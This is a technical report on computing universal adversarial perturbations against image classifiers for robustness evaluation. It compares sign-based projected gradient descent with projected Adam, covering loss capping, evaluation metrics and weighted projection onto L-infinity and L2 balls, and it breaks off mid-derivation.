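# Projected gradient descent and Adam for bounded adversarial perturbations optimised over a dataset

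## The problem: one bounded perturbation for many images

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier assign it to the wrong class. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation, usually written δ, is one fixed pattern that causes errors on most images it is added to. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found such patterns for six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

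Researchers compute these patterns to measure how robust a model is. A model's accuracy under the worst pattern found is only an upper limit on its accuracy under the worst pattern that exists, so a poor search makes the model look more robust than it is. Researchers often use one of two optimisers for this search. Projected gradient descent takes a step based on the gradient and, if the step leaves the allowed set, moves back to the nearest allowed point. Adam, a common optimiser for training neural networks, sizes the step for each coordinate using running averages of past gradients, and it needs the same projection after each step.

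### The bound and the objective

Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of a perturbation δ. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All perturbations with norm at most ε form a ball of radius ε, and ε is the attack's budget. The L-infinity ball is a cube, so each value can change by up to ε regardless of the others. In the L2 ball, a large change to one value limits how much the others can change.

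Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an L-infinity budget of 10 and an L2 budget of 2,000. Both are 4% of the images' average norms, which were about 250 and 50,000. The budgets are not interchangeable, because a pattern that changes all 150,528 values by 10 meets the L-infinity budget but has an L2 norm of about 3,900, which exceeds the L2 budget. When pixels run from 0 to 1, the L-infinity budget becomes 10/255, which *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) calls a popular choice.

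To find a harmful δ, an attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights. For each pixel value, the attacker's gradient gives the direction and rate at which a small change raises the loss. The loss is normally cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) sets out the per-image version of the problem, which is to find, for each image, the allowed perturbation that maximises its loss.

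For a universal perturbation the maximum moves outside the average:

maximise (1/N) Σᵢ loss(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here xᵢ is one of N images and yᵢ is its label. The gradient of this averaged loss with respect to δ is the average of the N input gradients, each taken at xᵢ + δ. Computing all N gradients at every step takes a lot of computation when N is 5,000 or 10,000, so most methods estimate the average from a mini-batch, a small random sample of the images.

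### Why one pattern needs a larger budget

At equal budget, an attack that chooses a separate perturbation for each image is at least as strong as one that uses a single perturbation for all of them, because it could choose the same perturbation every time. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, state this as a chain of inequalities: the expected loss on clean images is at most the worst loss under one shared δ, which is at most the loss when every image gets its own worst perturbation. The inequalities don't show how wide the gap between the two attacks is, but the paper gives two reasons to expect a wide one. First, the perturbation that is worst for one image is usually not the worst for another, so a shared δ is a compromise between images. Second, a per-image perturbation can weaken features already in the image,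 such as an edge, whereas a universal perturbation can't target features of unseen images and can only add structure of its own.

Published universal perturbations use larger budgets than per-image ones need. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) estimated the smallest L2 perturbation that changes a model's label for each image separately. It averaged 0.27% of the image's norm on the classifier CaffeNet and 0.19% on GoogLeNet. The universal budget of 4% is 15 to 20 times that, and the universal patterns still left the label unchanged on 14% of validation images for CaffeNet and 18% for GoogLeNet. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because a smallest perturbation stops just past the decision boundary while a universal one may use its whole budget. The gap looks narrower in L-infinity. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018)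 note that per-image perturbations of ε = 2 often do considerable damage on ImageNet, whereas work on universal ones uses ε = 10.

The difference is larger on a defended model. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier on per-image attacks using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and its accuracy was 46% under their strongest per-image attack. Shafahi and colleagues ran a universal attack on a CIFAR-10 model trained by the same method, and its accuracy fell from 87.25% to 86.1%.

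A random vector of L2 norm 2,000 fools CaffeNet on only about 10% of images, while the universal perturbation that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed at that norm fools it on about 85%. To explain the difference, they took the smallest label-changing perturbation for each of many images, which is perpendicular to the nearby decision boundary, and found that most of these directions lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. A random vector of norm 2,000 drawn from the span of the 100 leading directions fooled the model on nearly 38% of images not used to find the subspace. So although the images' gradients conflict, they also have a good deal in common, which an attack on the averaged loss exploits.

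That common part has to work on held-out images, which the attacker did not use to compute δ. With 10,000 training images, it largely does. The L-infinity pattern for the network ResNet-152 changed the label on 85.4% of the images used to compute it and on 84.0% of the validation set. Smaller training sets are less reliable. With 500 images, fewer than one per class, the same method still changed over 30% of validation labels on GoogLeNet. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that mini-batch gradient ascent on ResNet-152 changed 90.33% of validation labels with 10,000 images but only 18.87% with 500. On the older network AlexNet, the rate fell only from 96.30% to 89.20%.

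Overfitting may not fully explain the ResNet-152 result, because the smaller set probably also meant a much shorter search. With the paper's stated settings of 20 passes in batches of 125, the search updates δ 1,600 times for 10,000 images but only 80 times for 500. The paper's own method, which also adjusts the images and the model's weights during the search, reached 83.92% from 500 images, so the images themselves were not the obstacle. Shafahi and colleagues compensated for the shorter search by making 100 passes over 500 images, compared with 10 over the larger sets, but still found that attacks became much stronger once there were more training images than classes.

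### From DeepFool steps to gradient ascent

The original 2016 method builds δ from per-image DeepFool steps instead of maximising the averaged loss. DeepFool is an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label. It treats the classifier as linear around the current point, so each decision boundary becomes a flat surface. It computes the distance to each surface, moves straight to the nearest one, and repeats from the new point until the label changes.

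The universal version starts from δ = 0 and goes through the training images one at a time. If the classifier already labels xᵢ + δ differently from xᵢ, the method skips that image. Otherwise it runs DeepFool from xᵢ + δ, adds the resulting step to δ, and projects δ back onto the ball of radius ε. It makes several passes and stops when the share of training images with changed labels reaches a target. Because each step is based on only one image, the step or the projection after it can undo what earlier steps achieved, and Shafahi and colleagues point out that the outer loop isn't guaranteed to converge. The method is also slow because it runs a separate iterative attack for each image it doesn't skip.

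Shafahi and colleagues replaced the DeepFool-based method with stochastic gradient ascent on the averaged loss. For each mini-batch, their method computes the average gradient with respect to δ, takes a step that raises the loss, and projects the result. They tried several optimisers, including Adam, and by default used the sign of the gradient. On ImageNet, they ran both methods on the same 5,000 training images for 10 passes with an L-infinity budget of 10. Gradient ascent used a step size of 1, and the DeepFool-based method used its authors' code and suggested parameters.

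| | InceptionV1 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy, no perturbation | 69.7% | 70.9% |
| Validation accuracy, DeepFool-based δ | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Validation accuracy, gradient-ascent δ | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time, DeepFool-based | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time, gradient ascent | 482 s | 953 s |

Gradient ascent was about 20 times faster than the DeepFool-based method on InceptionV1 and 6 times faster on VGG16, and it reduced the models' accuracy far more. Both methods stopped after ten passes, so we can't tell from this experiment how low accuracy would have fallen if the DeepFool-based method had run longer. The accuracy gap was smaller on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8, where accuracy fell to 13.9% with gradient ascent and 20.0% with the DeepFool-based method.

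Later figures also favour gradient ascent, but the size of its lead depends heavily on how carefully the DeepFool-based method is run. In the 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues, gradient ascent changed 90.33% of validation labels on ResNet-152 and the DeepFool-based method 57.36%, both using 10,000 images and the usual budget. The paper that introduced the DeepFool-based method had reported 84.0% under the same conditions, which would reduce the lead from 33 points to 6. On this evidence, gradient ascent is the better method and needs much less computation, but the larger estimates of its advantage in strength are probably due partly to DeepFool runs that fell short of what the method can achieve.

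### Capping the loss

The attacker wants to cause many errors and uses the average cross-entropy loss as a proxy. This average can rise without any more errors, because an image's loss, −log p, grows without bound as p, the probability assigned to its correct class, approaches zero. A single image can therefore dominate the average.

Suppose there are ten images and ten classes. Pattern A raises the loss on one image to 40 and leaves the other nine correctly classified with a loss of 0.1 each. Pattern B makes the model misclassify all ten, each with a loss of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 5% for the correct class. The average loss is 4.09 for A and 3.0 for B, so maximising the average selects A, which causes one error, over B, which causes ten.

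Shafahi and colleagues replace the loss on each image with min(loss, β). With β = 9, pattern A scores 0.99 and pattern B still scores 3.0. The cap also changes the gradient, because an image contributes nothing once its loss passes β, and the remaining images determine the step. Without the cap, images that the model already misclassifies with confidence keep contributing strongly, while images that it still classifies correctly with confidence contribute almost nothing, because the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the model's output scores shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. The attack was more successful with β = 9 than with no cap when they tested it on the network Inception-V3, repeating the test over five random subsets of the training data.

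An image is certainly misclassified once the probability of its correct class falls below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, because some other class must then have a higher probability. This threshold corresponds to a loss of log K, about 6.9 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a cap of β = 9 takes effect only after the model has misclassified the image. Mummadi and colleagues, who describe the same problem as a winner-takes-all tendency, cap the loss at −log 0.2, or about 1.6. An image can reach this cap while still classified correctly, if every other class has a probability below 20%. The lower cap does more to stop a few images from dominating the optimisation, but some images may stop contributing before they are misclassified. Neither paper compares the two values.

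### Two measures of strength

Attacked accuracy is the share of perturbed images that the model still classifies correctly, so a lower value means a stronger attack. The fooling ratio is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds δ, so a higher value means a stronger attack. The fooling ratio needs no true labels, and the 2021 survey by Zhang and colleagues calls it the most widely adopted measure. Shafahi and colleagues prefer accuracy because the fooling ratio can rise when a perturbation turns a wrong prediction into a right one.

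Attacked accuracy and fooling ratio can rank two perturbations differently because of images the model already misclassified. If a model classifies 70 of 100 images correctly, one perturbation might make it misclassify 50 of the 70 and change no other predictions, which gives an attacked accuracy of 20% and a fooling ratio of 50%. A second perturbation might make it misclassify only 45 of the 70, but also change 25 of the 30 wrong predictions to other wrong labels. Attacked accuracy is then 25% and the fooling ratio 70%, so the second perturbation is stronger only by fooling ratio. Attacked accuracy also doesn't determine the fooling ratio, even when the original accuracy is known. For example, gradient ascent reduced InceptionV1's accuracy from 69.7% to 19.8%, which is compatible with any fooling ratio from 49.9% to 100%.

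Attacked accuracy measures robustness more directly than the fooling ratio does, provided clean accuracy is reported with it. Fooling ratios from different papers may not be comparable, because papers don't always define the term the same way. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz et al., 2020) defines it for untargeted attacks as the share of images the model misclassifies. By that definition, InceptionV1 would have a fooling ratio of 30.3% with no perturbation.

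## How each method updates the perturbation

Sign PGD and projected Adam run the same loop and differ only in how they turn a gradient into a step. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato et al., 2019) describes every PGD attack as an optimiser followed by a projection, with the sign function and Adam as two possible optimisers. The paper's loop attacks one image at a time. A universal perturbation uses the same loop, but with the gradient averaged over a batch of images.

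### The sign step

Sign PGD starts from δ = 0 or from a random point inside the ball, then repeats four lines:

1. Sample a mini-batch B of images with their labels.
2. Average the gradient over the batch: g = (1/|B|) Σ ∇ loss(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).
3. Form the update: u = α · sign(g).
4. Project δ + u onto the ball to get the new δ.

The function sign(g) is +1 where the gradient is positive, −1 where it is negative and 0 where it is zero, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly the step size α before the projection. The projection clips each value of δ for an L-infinity ball and rescales the whole of δ for an L2 ball. The method is called projected gradient descent, although the attacker uses it to increase the loss. Some papers call the mini-batch version stochastic PGD, or SPGD.

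Sign PGD has to average the gradients over images before taking the sign, as in Shafahi and colleagues' update. Suppose the gradients for three images at one pixel value are +0.9, −0.1 and −0.1. Their average is about +0.23, so sign PGD raises the value. Following the majority of the three signs instead would lower the value, and the averaged loss would fall.

### The Adam step

In an attack, Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) keeps two running averages for each coordinate of δ: m, an average of past gradients, and v, an average of past squared gradients. Both start at zero. All operations below act on each coordinate separately, and t counts the steps so far.

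1. Sample a mini-batch B.
2. Average the gradient over the batch to get g.
3. Update the first moment: m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g.
4. Update the second moment: v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².
5. Correct the bias: m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ).
6. Form the update: u = α · m̂/(√v̂ + c).
7. Project δ + u onto the ball.

Kingma and Ba's default decay rates are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. The stabilising constant c is 10⁻⁸ by default. Papers usually write it as ε, but this report uses ε for the budget. The original algorithm subtracts the update because it minimises a loss, while an attacker adds the update to increase the loss.

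Line 5 corrects for both averages starting at zero. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) illustrates the problem with a gradient that always equals b. After t steps, m is only (1 − β₁ᵗ)b and v is only (1 − β₂ᵗ)b², so dividing by the two factors recovers b and b² from the first step onward. Without the correction, v would be too small by a larger factor than m, and the steps would be too long. With the default rates and a constant gradient, the first step would be 3.2α and the twelfth about 6.6α. An attack with α = 1 and an L-infinity budget of 10 would then reach the edge of the ball in three steps instead of ten. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, write out Adam for the bounded attack problem without the correction.

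The constant c prevents division by zero and usually has no other visible effect. It can matter when gradients are tiny, as they can be on images the model classifies correctly with confidence. Adam's first step is αg/(|g| + c), which is almost α in size when |g| is far above 10⁻⁸ but only half of α when |g| equals 10⁻⁸. Pixel gradients are 255 times smaller when pixels run from 0 to 255 than when they run from 0 to 1, so the same c shrinks the step by a larger fraction on the 0 to 255 scale. Sign PGD has no such constant and takes a full step however small the gradient.

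In a universal attack, m and v carry over from one batch to the next because there is only one δ, whereas an attack on separate images starts both at zero for each image. After 40 steps on a single image, the oldest squared gradient still has 96% of the weight of the newest, so v̂ is close to a plain average over the whole run. After 1,600 steps on a universal perturbation, the oldest has only 20% of the weight of the newest. The weights in m fall much faster, halving about every seven steps.

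### Steepest ascent under each norm

A small step u changes the loss by about gᵀu. The steepest ascent step maximises gᵀu among all steps of a given size, so it depends on the norm used to measure size. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, describe PGD attacks as steepest ascent followed by projection. Attackers typically measure the step with the same norm that bounds the perturbation. Maini and colleagues explain that attackers prefer steepest ascent to plain gradient steps because the gradient at δ = 0 is usually too small to make much progress.

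A small step u changes the loss by about Σgᵢuᵢ, where g is the gradient. Under an L-infinity limit, each coordinate of u can be as large as α in either direction, regardless of the others. Each term gᵢuᵢ therefore reaches its maximum, α|gᵢ|, when uᵢ = α · sign(gᵢ). The best step is α · sign(g), which raises the loss by about α · Σ|gᵢ|.

Under an L2 limit, the coordinates share one Euclidean length α. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

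gᵀu ≤ ‖g‖₂ ‖u‖₂ ≤ α‖g‖₂

and both sides are equal only when u points along g and uses the full length. The best step is therefore the normalised gradient, αg/‖g‖₂.

For two coordinates with gradients 0.4 and −0.1 and a step size of α = 1, the sign step (1, −1) gains 0.5 under the L-infinity limit, while the gradient scaled to the same limit, (1, −0.25), gains 0.425. Under the L2 limit, the normalised gradient gains 0.41, while a sign step scaled to length 1 gains 0.35.

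With many coordinates, using the raw gradient under an L-infinity limit loses much more than using a sign step under an L2 limit. If the 150,528 entries of a gradient were normally distributed, a sign step would achieve about 80% of the best possible gain under an L2 limit. The gradient itself, scaled to fit an L-infinity limit, would achieve only about 27%, because its largest entry would reach the limit while most coordinates barely moved. Real gradients aren't normally distributed, and an attacker can also take longer gradient steps and let the projection clip them, so these figures only illustrate the asymmetry.

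The attacker can penalise the step's length instead of fixing it. If the penalty is proportional to the squared L-infinity norm of the step, the best step is a multiple of ‖g‖₁ · sign(g), which shrinks as the gradient shrinks. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows this for the equivalent minimisation problem. Sign PGD drops the factor ‖g‖₁ and keeps α, a variant that *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) lists as normalised steepest descent.

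Bernstein and Newhouse find it puzzling that sign-based steps work well in training, since nothing about a network's weights singles out the L-infinity norm. But an L-infinity attack uses that norm for its budget, which is a good reason to expect sign-like steps to do well there. This applies to Adam too, because its steps are often close to sign steps. The argument doesn't support either method in an L2 attack, where the normalised gradient is the natural choice. It also covers only a single small step before projection, so it can't determine which method finds the stronger δ after hundreds of steps.

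### From the sign to AdaGrad and Adam

For any nonzero number g, sign(g) = g/|g| = g/√(g²). *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses this identity to connect sign descent to Adam. For an attack, as Tao and colleagues (2026) point out, it means that sign PGD is ordinary gradient ascent in which coordinate i has its own step size, α/|gᵢ|. With α = 1, a coordinate with gradient 0.4 gets a step size of 2.5 and one with gradient 0.001 gets a step size of 1,000, so both move by 1. The step size depends only on the current gradient.

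Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, start from the same identity and ask what happens when the denominator includes earlier gradients. They replace gᵢ² under the root with the average of all squared gradients so far and let the step size decay as α/√t. The update becomes

uᵢ = α · gᵢ / √(sum of all squared gradients at i so far)

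which is AdaGrad, an older optimiser that shortens a coordinate's steps as its squared gradients add up.

Adam differs from AdaGrad by averaging squared gradients with more weight on recent ones, and by using the running average m̂ in the numerator instead of the current gradient. Kingma and Ba show that Adam becomes AdaGrad in the limit as β₂ approaches 1, with β₁ = 0 and a step size of α/√t, but only with bias correction.

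Adam with both decay rates set to zero is sign PGD. Then m = g and v = g², so the update is αg/√(g²), which equals α sign(g) apart from the tiny constant c. With only β₁ set to zero and no bias correction, Adam becomes RMSprop, an earlier optimiser. Bernstein and Newhouse recall that RMSprop's inventors described it as "the mini-batch version of just using the sign of the gradient".

Adam's first bias-corrected step is a sign step for any decay rates. At t = 1, m = (1 − β₁)g, and dividing by 1 − β₁ gives m̂ = g. Similarly, v̂ = g², so m̂/√v̂ = sign(g). A one-step Adam attack with α equal to the budget is therefore the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which sign PGD extends to multiple steps. The steps of Adam and sign PGD differ only once a coordinate's gradient changes.

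Balles and Hennig (2017), in *Dissecting Adam*, give a formula for how far they separate. Leaving out c, they rewrite Adam's update as

m/√v = sign(m) · 1/√(1 + r), where r = (v − m²)/m²

In Adam, the sign of a coordinate's average gradient sets the direction of its step. The step's length depends on r, the estimated ratio of the gradient's variance to its squared mean. A coordinate whose gradient never changes has r = 0 and moves by the full α. If the variance equals the squared mean, r is 1 and the coordinate moves by 0.71α.

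Balles and Hennig give a rationale for this damping. They show that if a noisy gradient has the right sign with probability ρ, the best factor by which to multiply its sign step is 2ρ − 1. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation equal to the size of the mean gradient, that factor is 0.68, close to Adam's 0.71. The match is weaker than it looks, because the calculation is for the sign of the current gradient, while Adam uses the sign of an average, which is more reliable and needs less damping.

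Adam can also take steps longer than α. This happens when v is smaller than m², which makes r negative. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, prove that v is at least m² for every sequence of gradients only when β₁ and β₂ are equal. With the default rates, a coordinate moves by about 3.2α when its gradient becomes nonzero after a long time at zero. A gradient that grows by 11% at every iteration eventually produces steps of about 7.3α, which exceeds the 3.2α that Kingma and Ba give as the upper limit. So α is a typical step length for Adam, not a strict maximum as it is for sign PGD.

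### One coordinate over three steps

Suppose the averaged gradient at one pixel value is 0.4, 0.4 and −0.1 over three successive steps. Assume also that α = 1, Adam uses its default decay rates, and the budget is large enough that the projection never changes the perturbation.

On each of the first two steps, Adam has m̂ = 0.4 and √v̂ = 0.4, so it moves by +1, as sign PGD does. On the third step, m = 0.9 × 0.076 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0584, and dividing by 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 gives m̂ = 0.215. The corrected second moment v̂ is 0.110, so √v̂ = 0.332. Adam therefore moves by 0.215/0.332, about +0.65, while sign PGD moves by −1.

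The table adds four related updates. Momentum ascent here means adding α times the bias-corrected average m̂.

| Update | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.10 | +0.70 |
| Momentum ascent | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.22 | +1.02 |
| Sign PGD | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sign of the momentum | +1 | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Adam with β₁ = 0 | +1 | +1 | −0.30 | +1.70 |
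| Adam | +1 | +1 | +0.65 | +2.65 |

Sign PGD gives the weak gradient of −0.1 the same weight as the two stronger ones and undoes half of its progress. If the −0.1 came from an unrepresentative batch, Adam's response is better. But the loss may really have started to fall as the pixel value rises. If the gradient stays at −0.1, Adam keeps raising the pixel value through the seventh step, reaching about +3.5, while sign PGD falls to −3. Adam then comes back slowly because the two early gradients of 0.4 keep v̂ high. Its twentieth step lowers the value by only about 0.53.

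### Normalisation, momentum and per-coordinate scaling

Three separate techniques produce the differences in that table. Normalisation makes the length of a step independent of the gradient's overall scale. Momentum sets the direction from an average or sum of past gradients instead of the current one alone. Per-coordinate scaling gives each coordinate its own step size, based on the size of its gradients.

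Normalisation matters because implementation choices can change the scale of the gradient. If an attacker's code sums the loss over a batch of 128 images instead of averaging it, every gradient becomes 128 times larger, and plain gradient ascent takes steps 128 times longer. Sign PGD's steps don't change, and neither do Adam's, apart from the effect of c, because m̂ and √v̂ grow by the same factor.

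The momentum iterative fast gradient sign method (MI-FGSM) is the best-known attack that combines momentum with sign steps. It divides each gradient by its L1 norm, adds the result to a decaying sum of earlier normalised gradients, and steps along the sign of the sum (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*). With a decay factor of zero, MI-FGSM is sign PGD without the random start. The version for L2 attacks divides the sum by its L2 norm instead of taking signs.

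Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its L1 norm because the gradient's size varies between iterations. If the norm is 10 at one step and 1,000 at the next, the two gradients contribute equally to MI-FGSM's sum, apart from the decay, whereas the second contributes about 100 times as much as the first to Adam's average.

| Method | Normalisation | Momentum | Per-coordinate scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
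| Plain gradient ascent | none | no | no |
| Momentum ascent | none | yes | no |
| Normalised gradient, g/‖g‖₂ | whole gradient | no | no |
| Sign PGD | each coordinate | no | by the current gradient, so all steps are equal |
| MI-FGSM | whole gradient, then each coordinate | yes | by the current momentum, so all steps are equal |
| RMSprop | each coordinate | no | by an average of squared gradients |
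| Adam | each coordinate | yes | by an average of squared gradients |

Moving from sign PGD to Adam therefore changes both the momentum and the quantity that scales each coordinate. If Adam produces a stronger δ, either change could be responsible. MI-FGSM and RMSprop each change roughly one of the two, although MI-FGSM also divides the gradient by its L1 norm.

AdaMI, the attack proposed in a 2025 paper by Tao and colleagues, uses Adam-like scaling, but its denominator averages the squares of the momentum instead of the squares of the gradient. If a coordinate's gradient alternates between +0.4 and −0.4, its momentum is small and its squared gradient is large, so Adam's steps settle at about 5% of α. In AdaMI the denominator is also small, so the steps return to the full step size, which AdaMI lowers over time to aid convergence.

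Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, trained small image classifiers with two altered versions of Adam. One randomly shuffled the damping factors 1/√(1 + r) among coordinates, and the other replaced them all with their average. Both performed much like the original, which suggests that momentum and the sign accounted for most of Adam's performance and that it hardly mattered which coordinate got which factor.

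Orvieto and Gower (2025, *In Search of Adam's Secret Sauce*) found a larger role for the scaling when they trained language models with 160 million parameters. They tuned each optimiser carefully and measured prediction error as perplexity, for which lower is better.

| Scaling | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Sign only | 36.78 | 23.23 |
| Average of squared gradients | 27.04 (RMSprop) | 21.86 (Adam) |

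Adding momentum to the sign step lowered perplexity by 13.6 points. Replacing the sign with Adam's scaling lowered it by another 1.4, which still mattered in practice because Adam matched the tuned sign-momentum method with three quarters of the training budget. Without momentum, the same change in scaling lowered perplexity by 9.7 points, so the gain from each change depends on whether the other is present. These results come from training millions of weights with no hard bound on their size, and the relative gains could be quite different for a single bounded pattern of pixels.

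## Keeping the perturbation inside the bound

An attacker has to keep δ within the budget, whereas a network's weights can usually take any value during training. Sign PGD and projected Adam both enforce the budget by projecting δ to the nearest allowed point after every step, which can undo part of that step. How much it undoes depends on the norm, the optimiser and what counts as "nearest".

### Clipping and rescaling

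The L-infinity ball limits each coordinate of δ separately, so projection after a step clips each one to the range from −ε to ε. With ε = 10, projection turns (14, −3, 10.5) into (10, −3, 10).

In the L2 ball, projection multiplies the vector q by ε/‖q‖₂ whenever ‖q‖₂ exceeds ε. This gives the nearest point in the ball, because by the triangle inequality every point in the ball is at least ‖q‖₂ − ε away from q, and the rescaled vector is exactly that far away. Rescaling shrinks every coordinate and keeps the perturbation's direction, whereas clipping changes the direction because it shrinks only the coordinates that exceed the limit.

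A sign attack that starts at δ = 0 and takes T steps of size ε/T can't leave the L-infinity ball, so it needs no projection. Tao and colleagues (2025) point out that this guarantee no longer holds when each coordinate has its own adaptive step size. Adam needs the projection even with α = ε/T, because some of its steps can be longer than α.

### The valid pixel range

Perturbed pixel values must also stay between 0 and 255. If a value is 250 and δ adds 10, the attacker has to cut the sum to 255. In a per-image attack, the two limits combine into one smaller box, since each coordinate of δ must lie between −ε and ε and also between −x and 255 − x, where x is the original pixel value. Tao and colleagues note that the usual clipping operation is the exact projection onto that box.

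A universal attack projects δ onto the ball of radius ε, and separately clips each perturbed image xᵢ + δ to the valid pixel range before passing it to the model. The pixel limit can't be built into δ itself because it differs by image. If one image has the value 0 at some position and another has 255, the only change there that keeps both valid is zero. Over thousands of images, requiring δ to keep every image valid would exclude almost every perturbation.

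The second clip affects the gradient. When xᵢ + δ exceeds 255 at some position, a small change to δ there leaves the clipped image the same. That image's gradient is therefore zero at that position, and only the other images in the batch can contribute to the averaged gradient there. The attacker can avoid these zeros by computing gradients on unclipped images, but then optimises δ on different inputs from those used to measure its strength.

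Clipping also makes the perturbation smaller than the bound allows on very dark or very bright images. *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*, a 2020 report on attacks that add random noise, gives an algorithm that scales the noise so that it has the intended size after clipping. This suits attacks on separate images, but in a universal attack the scale would vary from image to image, so the images would no longer share one δ. Universal attacks leave the clipped perturbation smaller than the bound on such images.

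### Which point is nearest for Adam

So far "nearest" has meant nearest in ordinary Euclidean distance, but Adam's step implies a different measure. Leaving out the constant c, Adam's update α · m̂/√v̂ is the u that maximises

Σ m̂ᵢuᵢ − (1/2α) Σ √v̂ᵢ uᵢ²

The first sum is the expected gain in loss, and the second is a penalty on movement. A coordinate with large past gradients has a large √v̂ᵢ, so moving it costs more. If the attacker maximises the same expression over only those steps that keep δ inside the ball, the answer is the usual Adam step followed by a projection that minimises

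Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − qᵢ)², with wᵢ = √v̂ᵢ

Here z is the projected point. Kingma and Ba's original Adam algorithm has no projection because it doesn't constrain the variables. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) includes this weighted projection in its general form of adaptive methods.

The weights don't affect projection onto the L-infinity ball. Each term of the sum involves only one coordinate, and multiplying (zᵢ − qᵢ)² by a positive number doesn't change which allowed zᵢ minimises it. *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (2019) notes that the weight has no effect in one dimension, and projection onto a box is a set of separate one-dimensional problems. So when Zhang and colleagues update their universal perturbation with Adam and then clip it to the range from −ε to ε, they take an exact projected step in Adam's geometry. Tao and colleagues (2026)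 give an equation for their attack that multiplies the coordinates by a weight-dependent factor before clipping them, but projection onto a box doesn't require that factor.

The L2 ball is different because its limit ties the coordinates together. Setting the derivative of Σ wᵢ(zᵢ − qᵢ)² + λ Σ zᵢ² to zero gives

zᵢ = wᵢqᵢ/(wᵢ + λ)

where λ is a single positive number that makes the length of z equal to ε. The length of z falls steadily as λ grows, so a simple bisection search finds λ at little cost compared with computing a gradient. Coordinates with small weights shrink the most. Only when all the weights are equal do all coordinates shrink by the same factor, as they do in ordinary rescaling.

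Suppose q = (5, 6), the weights are 4 and 1, and ε = 5. Then λ = 1 and the weighted projection gives (4, 3), while rescaling gives (3.20, 3.84). The rescaled point is closer to q in ordinary distance (2.81 against 3.16) but further in squared weighted distance (17.6 against 13).

The difference matters because it changes where the attack ends up. Suppose the averaged gradient stays constant. Under "Adam, then rescale", δ stops changing when it points in the same direction as Adam's step, m̂/√v̂. With a constant gradient and no noise, this is the sign vector, in which every coordinate has the same size. Under the weighted projection, a fixed point has to satisfy

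(wᵢ + λ)δᵢ = wᵢδᵢ + αm̂ᵢ

which simplifies to δᵢ = αm̂ᵢ/λ. The perturbation then points along the average gradient, which is the best direction in an L2 ball. For the earlier example of a gradient of (0.4, −0.1) and a budget of 1, rescaling settles at (0.71, −0.71) and raises the loss by 0.35. The weighted projection settles at (0.97, −0.24) and raises it by 0.41. A smaller step size doesn't remove this gap, because the endpoint under rescaling doesn't depend on α. In a real attack the gradient changes as δ moves, so the size of the loss will differ, but "Adam, then rescale" keeps the same bias towards coordinates with small gradients.

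Convergence proofs for adaptive methods also rely on weighted projection. *Convergence of adaptive algorithms for weakly convex constrained optimization* (2020) uses the fact that a weighted projection never increases the weighted distance between two points. Ordinary rescaling can increase this distance. For example, with weights of 100 and 1, rescaling (5, 6) to length 5 raises its squared weighted distance from the allowed point (5, 0) from 36 to 338. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *ZO-AdaMM*, also find that the weighted distance matters for the convergence of Adam-type methods. Their method estimates gradients without direct access to them, and they apply it to per-image and universal attacks.

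An attacker with an L2 bound can use the weighted projection or drop Adam's per-coordinate scaling. Momentum with a normalised gradient weights every coordinate equally, so ordinary rescaling is the right projection for it. With Adam, the attacker also has to choose the step size α carefully, because a step that moves 150,528 values by α each has an L2 length of about 388α.

### Momentum at the boundary

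Projection changes δ but leaves Adam's two running averages as they were. Adam can therefore keep pushing a coordinate outwards after the gradient has turned inwards.

Take a coordinate that rests at +ε after a long run of gradients equal to g, where g is positive, so that m̂ = g and √v̂ = g. The gradient then flips to −g and stays there. After k more steps, with a decay rate of 0.9,

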